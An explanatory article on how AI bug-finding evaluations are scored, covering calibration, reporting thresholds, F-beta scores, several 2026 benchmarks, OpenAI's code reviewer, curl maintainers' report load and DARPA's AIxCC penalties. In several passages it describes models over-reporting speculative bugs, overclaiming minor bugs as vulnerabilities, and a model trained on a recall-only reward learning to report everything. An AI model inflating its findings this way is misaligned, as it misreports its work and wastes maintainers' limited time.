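# Penalising false positives in bug-finding evaluations and the effect on model confidence

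## How bug-finding is scored and what calibration means

A bug is a flaw that makes a program behave in a way its programmers did not intend. Some bugs merely annoy users, while others are vulnerabilities that an attacker can use to take over a machine or read private data. Programmers have searched for bugs with automatic tools for decades, and they now also use large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and code. These models can read a program, run it and describe what seems to be wrong with it. To measure how well a model finds bugs, evaluators give it code whose bugs they already know and score what it reports.

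Recall-only scoring credits a model for the real bugs it finds and ignores its false reports. Precision-aware scoring also lowers the score for false reports. The choice matters most for bugs the model is unsure of, because recall-only scoring doesn't penalise wrong guesses. Penalising false reports gives the model a reason to withhold doubtful ones, but it doesn't necessarily make the model better at judging its own findings.

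### Findings, false reports and missed bugs

In a bug-finding task, a model is given a body of code and returns a list of findings, each claiming that a particular piece of code contains a particular bug. In *PROBE* (2026), a test of coding agents (language models that work through a codebase with software tools), each finding has to include a description of the bug, the code in question and its line numbers. The evaluators then compare the findings with an answer key of known bugs. Two descriptions of the same bug can be worded quite differently, so the *PROBE* team matches them in two steps. It first uses six measures of similarity to discard pairs of descriptions that have little in common, and then asks a language model whether fixing the root cause of either bug would also fix the other.

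A finding that describes a real bug is a true positive. One that describes no real bug is a false positive, or false report. A real bug that appears nowhere on the list is a missed bug, or false negative. Two ratios follow from these counts:

- precision = true positives / all reported findings
- recall = true positives / all real bugs

Tests of bug detectors counted false reports long before language models took up the work: Cifuentes, Hoermann and colleagues (2009), in *BegBunch*, a benchmark for tools that search programs in the C language, put the number of false reports among the questions that any such benchmark must answer. Their results also show how far the two ratios can come apart. The benchmark contained 171 buffer overflows, places where a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory. Parfait, the team's own tool, found 53 of them and made no false reports. Splint,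 an older tool, found 49 and made 359 false reports. Recall was therefore 31% for Parfait and 29% for Splint, while precision was 100% and 12%. Recall-only scoring would rank the tools almost level, though a programmer using Splint would have to read about eight reports for each real bug. (Splint works better with annotations in the code, which the team did not add, and the team published the figures to demonstrate its test software, so they are a poor guide to which tool was better.)

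Precision alone is no better as a target, because a tool that reports nothing has a precision of 100% under the convention in *BegBunch*. Evaluators therefore look at both precision and recall, or combine them into a single number such as an F-beta score.

Bug-finding scores are based on what a tool reported and what it missed, not on how often it correctly reported nothing. Cifuentes and colleagues note that those correct non-reports could in theory be counted for a given type of bug, for instance by listing every place where the program accesses a buffer and subtracting the faulty ones. They decided against it because the resulting figure is hard to interpret.

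### Calibration and discrimination

Precision and recall describe the list of bugs that the model submits to the evaluator. The model chooses that list from a set of candidates, some of which look more likely to be real than others. It may write down a probability for each candidate, which is its stated confidence. Researchers can also estimate confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of its answer.

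A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate at every level, so the findings it holds with 80% confidence are real 80% of the time. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the standard illustration from weather forecasting, which they take from the statistician A. P. Dawid: it should rain on a fraction *t* of the days to which the forecaster gives a probability *t* of rain. They distinguish this from a much weaker requirement, that the forecaster's average prediction match the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster can meet the weaker requirement and still be badly wrong on both wet and dry days, as long as the errors cancel.

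Discrimination is the ability to give real bugs higher confidence than false ones, and it depends only on the order of the candidates. Researchers often measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen real bug has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. For example, *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.86 on factual questions, using the average log-probability of the words in the model's answer as confidence.

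Neither calibration nor discrimination implies the other. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. A forecaster who gives every wet day 20% and every dry day 10% discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

### The reporting threshold

Suppose that a real finding earns *g* points, a false one costs *c* points, and a candidate that the model keeps to itself earns nothing. If the probability that a candidate is real is *p*, then reporting it brings an expected

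*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

points. Reporting beats silence when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* × (*g* + *c*) > *c*, and so

*p* > *c* / (*g* + *c*).

The right-hand side is the reporting threshold. It depends only on the ratio of *c* to *g*, so doubling both changes nothing. With *g* = 1, a cost of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a cost of 3 at 75% and a cost of 9 at 90%. Kalai and colleagues give the same rule for factual questions, in the form *L*/(1 + *L*) for an error penalty of *L*. (An earlier version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, lists the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. That is a slip, since the formula printed beside it gives 3.)

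With *c* = 0, which is recall-only scoring, the threshold is zero and every candidate with any chance of being real is worth reporting. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about tests that grade answers only as right or wrong, where a guess never scores worse than "I don't know" and the best strategy is therefore always to guess. The incentive is stronger in bug-finding. A factual question normally allows one answer, while a list of findings can grow without limit unless the evaluator caps it, and wrong guesses are never penalised however many there are.

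*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for deciding when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input. The system should answer when its probability of being right is above a cut-off and otherwise abstain, and the cut-off depends on how heavily errors are penalised relative to abstentions. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying this rule requires only determining whether the probability is above the cut-off, not estimating its exact value. If the cut-off is 80%, the system answers whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

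### Forty candidates under different penalties

For example, a calibrated model might search a codebase and find 40 possible bugs. It is 90% confident that each of the first 10 is real, 50% confident in each of the next 10, and 10% confident in each of the other 20. Because the model is calibrated, on average 9 of the first group are real, 5 of the second and 2 of the third, for a total of 16 real bugs. This example assumes the code contains no others.

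Recall-only scoring leads the model to report all 40. It finds every bug, and its precision is 40%.

Now let a real finding earn 1 point and a false one cost 2. The threshold is 2/3, or about 67%, so only the ten candidates at 90% are worth reporting. Nine are real and one is false, for a score of 9 − 2 = 7. Adding the candidates at 50% would bring in 5 points and lose 10. Reporting everything would earn 16 points for the real bugs and lose 48 for the 24 false ones, leaving −32. The same arithmetic gives the results for other penalties:

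| Cost of a false report | Reporting threshold | Findings reported | Real bugs among them | Precision | Recall | Score | Score for reporting all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 88% | 11 | 4 |
| 2 | 67% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 56% | 7 | −32 |
| 10 | 91% | 0 | 0 | none | 0% | 0 | −224 |

The model's probabilities are the same in every row, so its calibration and its ability to tell real bugs from false ones (AUROC 0.86) do not change. Precision rises from 40% to 90% as the penalty goes from 0 to 2 only because the model raises its threshold for reporting, so it no longer reports seven of the real bugs. A rise in precision after an evaluator introduces a penalty is therefore not evidence of better calibration.

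A fall in the number of reports shows even less. Suppose a model reacted to the penalty by keeping 10 of its 40 candidates at random. It would report as many findings as the model in the table, but on average only 4 would be real, and its average score would be 4 − 12 = −8. Moon (2026) argues in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* for distinguishing such cases when models answer factual questions under a stated penalty. Moon recommends publishing how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the stated threshold, and which items it chooses to answer, because abstention can rise for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

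### When the confidence is wrong

The example so far assumes that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose instead that only five of the ten candidates it rates at 90% are real. With a penalty of 2 for each false positive, the model still reports all ten, because 90% is above the threshold. Its score is 5 − 10 = −5, which is worse than if it had reported nothing.

Under recall-only scoring, this overconfidence doesn't affect the score. The model reports all 40 candidates and finds 12 real bugs. A calibrated model with the same candidates would hold the first ten at 50% instead of 90%, but it would also report all 40 and find the same 12. With a penalty of 2 for each false positive, the calibrated model reports nothing and scores 0, while the overconfident one scores −5. Bad luck is unlikely to explain a result like that. If each of the ten findings had an independent 90% chance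 of being real, five or fewer would be real about once in 600 runs. Smaller errors in confidence take many more findings to detect.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities it uses are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in these probabilities upset the rule's balance between mistakes and refusals. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of input, and tests this method on remote-sensing images from several sensors. By the same reasoning, a model that was overconfident about only one kind of bug would need a higher threshold for that kind.

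In the example with the ten bad candidates, calibration and discrimination both get worse, since the model now ranks ten candidates above ten others that are just as likely to be real. To separate the two effects, we can go back to the original 40 candidates, in three groups with true success rates of 90%, 50% and 10%, and vary only the confidence the model assigns to each group. The penalty for a false report is again 2.

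| Confidence in the three groups | Calibrated? | AUROC | Findings reported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 50%, 10% | yes | 0.86 | 10 | 7 |
| 40%, 40%, 40% | yes | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 95%, 80%, 30% | no, too high | 0.86 | 20 | 2 |
| 60%, 30%, 5% | no, too low | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |

Recall-only scoring gives all four models 16 points. With the penalty, the model that puts 40% on every candidate gains nothing from its perfect calibration, because it cannot tell which candidates are worth reporting. The model with inflated confidence ranks the candidates as well as the best model does, but it loses five points by reporting the ten that have only a 50% chance of being real bugs. Underconfidence also lowers the score, because the model that puts 60% on its best candidates withholds nine real bugs.

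Negative scores of this kind also occur in practice, at least outside bug-finding. Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all leading models in late 2025, and explained the scoring in the prompt. At thresholds equivalent to error penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored lower than they would have by never answering. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence.

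That reading depends on the models being told the penalty for a mistake and acting on it. In the 40-candidate example, a perfectly calibrated model scores −32 by reporting everything, which is the right choice if it hasn't been told that false reports are penalised. Evaluators have traditionally applied error penalties afterwards, without showing them to the model, so a bad score may reflect a sensible strategy for a different rule. Even when the rule is stated, a negative score can have causes other than overconfidence. Moon lists what a model needs to benefit from a stated rule: it must be allowed to abstain, it must compare the threshold with a probability of being right, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability. A failure at any of these points can push the score below zero.

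A good score is also ambiguous. A model that assigned its ten best candidates 70% confidence instead of 90% would report the same ten findings and earn the same 7 points, even though its confidence was 20 percentage points too low. Under a fixed penalty, errors in confidence affect the score only when they move a candidate across the threshold. To check the confidence levels directly, an evaluator has to ask the model for them and grade them. Statisticians do this with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score when the model states its true probability.

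## The case for counting only the bugs found

Recall-only scoring rewards a model for reporting even its wildest guesses. The main argument for accepting this is that a missed vulnerability can do far more harm than a wasted check. A false report takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, while a missed flaw can lead to a data breach. Pellew and Raza (2026), in *RealVuln*, a comparison of tools that scan code for vulnerabilities, point out that an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, while defenders have to find every flaw. The difference in harm is especially large for smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, note that attacks on these contracts often cause instant, irreversible losses.

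Suppose that checking a report costs $100, whether or not the bug is real, and that missing a real bug costs $20,000 on average. Reporting a candidate with probability *p* of being real then saves *p* × $20,000 and costs $100, so it pays whenever *p* is above 0.5%, or one real bug in 200 reports. The calculation assumes that somebody checks every report, which stops being true when maintainers receive more than they can read. The $20,000 must also be an average over all real bugs, including the many that no attacker ever uses.

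False reports can also be filtered out later, whereas no later check can recover a bug that the model didn't report. In the example with 40 candidates, a perfect filter applied to the full list would leave all 16 real bugs. It would leave nine if applied to the ten findings that the model reports when each false one is penalised 2 points. Peng and colleagues recommend that firms auditing smart contracts use AI agents to scan large codebases for common patterns, and human auditors to remove the false positives and look for flaws that depend on how a particular system works.

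The remaining argument for recall-only scoring is that it measures what a model can find, however cautious the model is. The four models in the earlier example, which differed only in their confidence, scored equally until false reports were penalised. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could do with a model may prefer the score without a penalty, since an attacker can test doubtful findings on a private copy of the target.

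A model that can find a flaw may still be unable to exploit it. Peng and colleagues collected 22 real attacks on smart contracts from after mid-February 2026, too late for any of the tested models to have seen them in training. The best agent described the vulnerability in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade. They then gave five agents six hours per case to carry out a profitable attack, and none succeeded in any of the 22. High recall may therefore overstate what an attacker would gain from a model's list of bugs.

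### F-beta scores and the threshold they imply

An evaluator who accepts the argument from unequal costs doesn't have to make false reports free. An F-beta score can favour recall heavily and still take precision into account:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, also write it in terms of counts:

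F-beta = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

TP is the number of true positives, FN the number of missed bugs and FP the number of false positives. Each missed bug adds β² to the denominator and each false positive adds 1. When β = 0 the score is precision, and as β grows it approaches recall.

Pellew and Raza recommend F3, in which β² is 9. They illustrate the choice with two imaginary scanners, one that finds 90% of the vulnerabilities with 30% precision and one that finds 40% with 90% precision. The winner depends on β:

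| Score | 90% recall, 30% precision | 40% recall, 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| F3 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

In code with 100 real bugs, the first scanner would find 90 and make 210 false reports, and the second would find 40 and make about four. Preferring the first means accepting roughly four more false reports for each additional real bug found. Under the assumptions above, that is well worth it, but a team with little time for checking might reasonably prefer the second.

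The reporting threshold follows from the formula in counts. Let *N* be the number of real bugs in the code and *n* the number of findings reported. Since TP + FN = *N* and TP + FP = *n*, the formula becomes

F-beta = (1 + β²) × TP / (β² × *N* + *n*).

Now add one more finding, with probability *p* of being real. On average the top of the fraction grows by (1 + β²) × *p*, and the bottom grows by 1. A fraction rises when the amount added to the top, divided by the amount added to the bottom, is larger than the fraction itself. The extra finding therefore raises the expected score when (1 + β²) × *p* > F, where F is the current score, or

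*p* > F / (1 + β²).

At an F3 of 0.75, the threshold is 0.75 / 10, so a finding with a 7.5% chance of being real is just worth reporting. The rule is approximate because a model has to estimate its score while it is still writing the list. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved that the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum achievable F1, provided the probabilities are calibrated. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (Chzhen, 2019) extended the result to every positive β.

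F3 allows more false reports than is suggested by the description people often give, that it weights recall nine times as heavily as precision. At a threshold of 7.5%, the model breaks even on about 12 false reports for each real bug, and this falls to nine only at a perfect score. Because no score can exceed 1, the threshold for F3 never rises above 10%, compared with 50% for F1 and 80% for F0.5.

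The 40 candidates from the previous section show how much this matters. Using the average number of real bugs in each group, the scores are:

| Findings reported | F0.5 | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 held at 90% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Those and the 10 held at 50% | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| All 40 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

With the same knowledge and confidence, a model would report 10 findings under F0.5, 20 under F1 and all 40 under F3. In this case, F3 leads to the same behaviour as recall-only scoring.

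### RealVuln

To test scanners on whole programs, Pellew and Raza collected 26 small Python web applications that their programmers had made vulnerable on purpose for teaching or hacking contests. They labelled 676 vulnerabilities by hand, along with 120 traps, pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. In one kind of trap, a login function passes the user's input to a database query. This looks as if it would let an attacker insert their own commands, but the database library makes the input harmless. A finding counts as correct if it gives the right file, an acceptable type of weakness and a line number within ten lines of the labelled code. All other findings count as false positives, whether or not they hit a trap.

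The 15 scanners were three conventional tools that mostly look for known patterns, ten general-purpose language models, and two systems designed for security work. One of those two, Kolega.Dev, is Pellew and Raza's own product. They disclose this conflict of interest, and they published their labels, scoring code and the scanners' raw output so that others can check the results. Five of the scanners show the range:

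| Scanner | Type | Precision | Recall | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | security system | 38.8% | 80.9% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general language model | 78.5% | 49.8% | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | general language model | 92.7% | 26.3% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Semgrep | conventional tool | 20.5% | 17.5% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| SecLab Taskflow Agent | security system | 60.5% | 7.7% | 0.14 | 0.08 |

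Pellew and Raza's figures only partly support their claim that security systems beat general models, and general models beat conventional tools, whichever of F1, F2 and F3 one uses. Every general model outscores every conventional tool on all three measures, but the security systems do not always beat the general models. Kolega.Dev comes first on F3 but sixth on F1, behind five general-purpose models. The SecLab agent, which examines only three to five categories of threat in each application, ranks near the bottom on all three measures.

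Whether Kolega.Dev or Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher depends on how heavily false reports are penalised. Their precision and recall imply about 547 real bugs and 863 false reports for Kolega.Dev, against 337 and 92 for Sonnet. Kolega.Dev's 210 additional bugs come with about 770 additional false reports, or nearly four each. Kolega.Dev has the higher F-beta score for any β above about 1.3, so the ranking doesn't depend on a value as high as 3. Part of Sonnet's shortfall is due to missing results rather than caution, because it returned results for only 23 of the 26 applications and the scoring counts every vulnerability in the other three as missed.

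The ranking is less secure for ordinary software. These applications average 26 vulnerabilities each, in about 20,000 lines of code altogether, and Pellew and Raza acknowledge that production code has fewer. If it had a tenth as many, and each scanner kept its recall and its number of false reports, Kolega.Dev's precision would fall to about 6% and its F3 to 0.36, below Sonnet's 0.46. On those assumptions, Sonnet, the more cautious scanner, ranks first once the number of bugs drops below about a fifth of its level in RealVuln, even though F3 strongly favours recall.

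### Two benchmarks that put recall first

EVMbench tests AI agents on smart contracts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), it draws on 117 serious vulnerabilities that human auditors found in 40 earlier audits (Peng and colleagues count 120). In its detection task, an agent examines a codebase and writes a report, and is scored on its recall of the known vulnerabilities and the audit rewards attached to them. Peng and colleagues, who reran the task with the same grading method, explain that a language model reads the agent's report alongside the description of each known vulnerability and decides whether the report contains it. The score is the proportion of known vulnerabilities that the model accepts as found, and anything else in the report has no effect.

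OpenAI counts only the bugs found because, when an agent reports something that the auditors did not, it has no reliable way to tell whether the report is a false positive or a real vulnerability that the auditors missed. Even the known vulnerabilities are open to dispute, since the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) judges at least four of them invalid. Recall is also where agents have most room to improve. OpenAI observed that they sometimes stop after finding one problem, and in Peng and colleagues' tests of 26 combinations of model and software, the best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 47.5% of the vulnerabilities. Peng and colleagues add that the scores probably understate how far agents are from replacing auditors, because neither their tests nor the original ones penalise false positives.

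CATTest is a benchmark for finding bugs in web applications. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, had an AI coding agent write 102 applications, then catalogued the bugs through repeated rounds of human and automatic testing. A model under test writes code that operates each application in a browser, then lists the bugs it found. The main result, the R-score, is the proportion of an application's known bugs that the model reported, averaged across applications. The paper also gives a P-score, based on the proportion of the model's reports that match a known bug. Like OpenAI, Hong and colleagues justify emphasising recall on the grounds that the answer key is incomplete, so some reports that match no known bug may describe real ones.

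The R-score differs slightly from recall-only scoring because, in an application with no known bugs, a model gets full marks for reporting nothing and zero for reporting anything. This rule has a large effect on one of the main comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 had an R-score of 42.57 and a P-score of 38.30 when it used a browser. When it only read the code, its R-score was 35.87 and its P-score was 10.60. Hong and colleagues conclude that a model without a browser massively over-reports speculative defects.

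The pass-or-fail results imply that 23 of the applications had no known bugs. Opus 4.7 passed 11 of these when it used the browser and none when it only read the code. If its lists of bugs agree with those verdicts, it found about 41% of the known bugs in the other 79 applications with the browser and 46% by reading the code. On these figures, reading the code has the lower R-score only because of the false reports on the 23 applications with no known bugs, and scoring strictly on recall would have ranked it above using the browser.

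### Indiscriminate reporting

The obvious objection is that these scores reward a model for reporting everything. F3 offers only limited protection against this. A scanner that found every bug, but whose reports were false nine times out of ten, would have an F3 of 0.53, slightly above Sonnet's 0.52 in RealVuln. Even F1 can reward this behaviour. Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier that cannot tell positive cases from negative ones maximises its expected F1 by labelling every case positive, however rare the positives are. They regard this as undesirable. The same result would apply to a model that was equally confident in all its candidates.

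Supporters of recall-first scoring can reply that evaluators should publish precision beside the main score, as Hong and colleagues do, so that readers can see whether high recall came with low precision. In CATTest, Opus 4.7 has the highest R-score, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, is only one point behind and has a P-score ten points higher. Many users would choose the older model on those figures. This reply works less well for EVMbench, because OpenAI cannot calculate a trustworthy precision without first establishing which of the additional reports are real.

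Publishing a second score also has no effect on a model trained only on the first. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the behaviour that earned a higher reward more likely. Hong and colleagues only evaluate existing models, but they describe the task in these terms, with the agent's score against the known bugs as its reward. If a developer trained a model with the R-score as the reward, an additional report could raise the reward but never lower it in any application with known bugs. Reporting something every time would lose reward on at most the 23 applications without known bugs. The P-score would reveal the many false reports that resulted, but it would not discourage the model from producing them.

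To change what the model learns, the developer has to count false reports in the reward and choose how heavily to penalise them. F3 would make the penalty very small, especially early in training, because its threshold for reporting a candidate is lower when the model's current score is lower. A model with an F3 of 0.10 would gain by reporting any candidate with more than a 1% chance of being real.

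## The case for charging for false reports

The calculation in favour of recall assumed that somebody checks every report. Software maintainers have limited time, so checking a false report takes time away from checking the others. Suppose a maintainer can check ten reports this week and receives all 40 candidates from the earlier example in no particular order. Sixteen are real, so ten checks turn up four bugs on average. If the model had sent only its ten best candidates, those ten checks would have turned up nine.

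A good ranking would solve this problem, since the maintainer could read only the top ten reports on the full list. But maintainers of popular software receive reports from many people and tools at once, with no common ranking across them.

Senders often have little reason to withhold doubtful reports. Many companies and projects pay bug bounties, which are rewards for valid reports, and a sender whose report is false usually loses only the effort of writing it. This is recall-only scoring with money in place of points. If a report takes $200 worth of work to prepare and earns $1,000 if valid, it is worth preparing only when its chance of being valid is above 20%. If a language model cuts the work to $2, that threshold drops to 0.2%, but the maintainer still has to do as much work to check each report.

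### The value of a review comment

OpenAI faced the same problem with a tool that it trained to review code. The tool reads a pull request, which is a proposed change to a codebase, and comments on the bugs it finds. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that they want the findings that maximise

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm).

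The first term is the chance that the comment is right, multiplied by the saving from catching the bug now. The second is the effort the developer spends checking the comment, whether it is right or wrong. The third is the chance that the comment is wrong, multiplied by any further damage from a false alarm, such as an unnecessary change to working code.

Trębacz and colleagues put no figures on these costs. For illustration, suppose that checking a comment costs $50 and that a false alarm does another $100 of damage:

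| Comment | Chance of being right | Saving if right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 50% | $600 | +$200 |
| Ordinary bug | 10% | $600 | −$80 |
| Serious security hole | 10% | $20,000 | +$1,860 |
| Spelling mistake in a note | 100% | $20 | −$30 |

Writing *S* for the saving, *V* for the cost of verification and *F* for the damage from a false alarm, a comment is worth making when

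*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

The threshold is 21% for the ordinary bug and 0.7% for the security hole. For the spelling mistake it is above 100%, so the comment isn't worth making even when it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example, a typo in a personal research notebook. The earlier calculation, with $100 for a check and $20,000 for a missed bug, uses the same formula with *F* set to zero.

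Trębacz and colleagues knowingly gave up some recall because they expect developers to bypass a noisy tool. As a hypothetical example, if developers read only half the comments from a reviewer that spots 80% of bugs, they learn of 40% of the bugs. If they read 90% of the comments from a reviewer that spots 60%, they learn of 54%. Trębacz and colleagues call their balance between precision and recall an opinionated guess, which users can change through instructions.

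They report that developers change their code after 52.7% of the tool's comments, and that over 80% of the reactions people leave on its comments are positive. By October 2025 the tool was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

Neither percentage measures precision. An author may change the code because complying is quicker than arguing, or may leave a real bug alone because it is too minor to fix. Out of 1,000 comments, 527 would lead to a change. If 50 of those changes were unnecessary and 150 of the other comments described real bugs, precision would be 63%. If 200 of the changes were unnecessary and all the other comments were wrong, it would be 33%. Authors also often make the change with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding system. Codex and the reviewer share an underlying model, so the change is not always an independent judgement. The 80% covers only comments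 that people chose to react to. If they reacted to one comment in 20, it would describe 50 comments out of 1,000.

The formula gives a different result when a machine reads the reports. OpenAI also runs automatic checks while training models to write code, and the results feed into the reward. Nobody has to read the false alarms, so *V* is close to zero, but when a check misses a bug, the model is rewarded for faulty code. The checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real pull requests often has to guess what the developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accept over-sensitive checks in training but want the deployed reviewer to raise fewer false alarms.

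They warn that one checker used for both jobs could fail at both. False alarms in training are harmful if they follow a pattern, because the model may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code to avoid them. The argument for over-sensitivity also applies only to checks on code that another model is learning to write, so it does not justify training the reviewer itself on recall alone. OpenAI trained its reviewer to make fewer incorrect or unimportant comments.

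### What reports cost maintainers in 2026

The internet company Cloudflare ran into this problem when it used language models to search its own code for bugs. The models included Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model known for its skill at finding vulnerabilities. According to Cloudflare, a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and findings hedged with words like "possibly" vastly outnumber the solid ones. Cloudflare considers this bias reasonable in an exploratory tool but "ruinous" in a triage queue, the list of reports awaiting review. It found Mythos Preview clearly better in this respect, particularly at combining several flaws into a working proof of concept.

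Companies that take bug reports from the public have begun to raise their requirements. CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won't stop the slop* reported in May 2026 that the code-hosting company GitHub had tightened its definition of a complete report after a sharp rise in submissions written with AI. Many had no proof of concept, relied on unrealistic attacks or covered problems that GitHub had already ruled out. Jarom Brown, a GitHub security engineer, wrote that some other bounty programmes had shut down entirely. GitHub's rule makes a report more work to prepare, while closing a programme removes the reward for submitting one.

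The best-documented case is curl, a program and software library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In posts from May 2026 that accompany his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that security reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. He was spending almost all his days on them, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

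By then, false reports were no longer the main cause of the team's workload. Stenberg had earlier complained about worthless AI-written reports, and curl had closed its bug bounty, but from about March 2026 the reports were better than ever. Halfway through the release cycle, the team had already confirmed a record 12 vulnerabilities for the next version. For each one, somebody had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a fix, work out when the bug first appeared and publish an advisory. Charging for false reports would have done little to reduce that work. OpenAI's formula does address it, because the developer incurs *V* for real findings too, which is a reason to leave out real bugs that hardly matter.

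Two scans of curl with Anthropic's systems show how much depends on the meaning of "false". In May 2026 Stenberg received the results of a Mythos scan that someone with access to the model had run for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the curl team spent several hours on them. In November 2026 the project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source software. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the team's verdicts:

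| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Bugs, but not vulnerabilities | Not bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The OSS Scanner list has a precision of 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any bug counts. If each real finding earned one point and each false one lost two, the list would score −75 under the strict definition and 33 under the loose one. The curl team had also raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which lowers the strict figure.

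Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He suggested that curl might reconsider taking part because the problems were so minor. One finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding described.

The Mythos report also described about 20 bugs without classifying them as vulnerabilities. Stenberg found barely any false positives among them and guessed that the scan had used a high threshold for certainty. The report was therefore reliable about ordinary bugs but not about vulnerabilities, although five vulnerability claims are too few to estimate a rate.

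### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, built a penalty for inaccuracy into its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source projects written in C and Java. The organisers had planted vulnerabilities in most of these projects.

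DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) awards up to 2 points for a proof of concept that crashes the program, 6 for a patch that fixes a vulnerability, and 1 for judging correctly whether a report sent out by the organisers is valid. These values fall by as much as half as the deadline approaches. A team can also earn points for a bundle, which links submissions about the same vulnerability. The total for each challenge is then multiplied by

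1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones. An inaccurate submission can be:

- a proof of concept that does not reproduce a crash
- a patch that does not apply, breaks the build, fixes no known vulnerability or duplicates the work of a better patch
- a wrong judgement of a report, or one that the team later replaced
- a wrong or duplicate bundle

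Some failures don't affect *r*. A second working proof for the same vulnerability earns nothing but doesn't lower *r*, because extra proofs help to test patches. Patches that build but fail the project's functional tests don't affect *r* either, because programmers routinely revise a patch after seeing test results.

The fourth power makes the multiplier very forgiving until most submissions are wrong. At 90% accuracy a team loses about 0.01% of its points, at 50% it loses 6%, and at 40% it loses 13%. DARPA wanted to encourage accuracy and discourage brute force. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the competition, add that the organisers tolerated moderate error rates so that teams would try new techniques. (The study's authors include staff of one of the organisers and a member of the winning team.)

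Suppose a team has submitted five accurate proofs worth 2 points each and five inaccurate ones. Its score is 10 × 0.9375 = 9.375. One more accurate proof raises the total to 12 points and the accuracy to 6/11, for a score of 11.49. One more inaccurate proof leaves the total at 10 and lowers the accuracy to 5/11, for a score of 9.11. The team therefore stands to gain about 2.11 points or lose about 0.26, and submitting pays when the chance of success is above

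0.26 / (2.11 + 0.26) = 11%.

For a team that submits only full-value proofs, the threshold for submitting another proof stays below 12% whatever its record. After five successes and no failures it is 0.4%, because one error barely changes the multiplier. A team with more points loses more from an error. If the five accurate submissions had been patches worth 6 points each, an inaccurate proof would lower the team's score by 0.78 points, and the threshold would be about 24%.

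Teams rarely had to gamble on proofs, because they could run each one before sending it. Patches were harder to verify, and their accuracy varied widely:

| Team | Patch accuracy | Points lost to the multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 83.8% | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 79.2% | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 31.7% | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 23.3% | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 100% | 0.1 | 135.9 |

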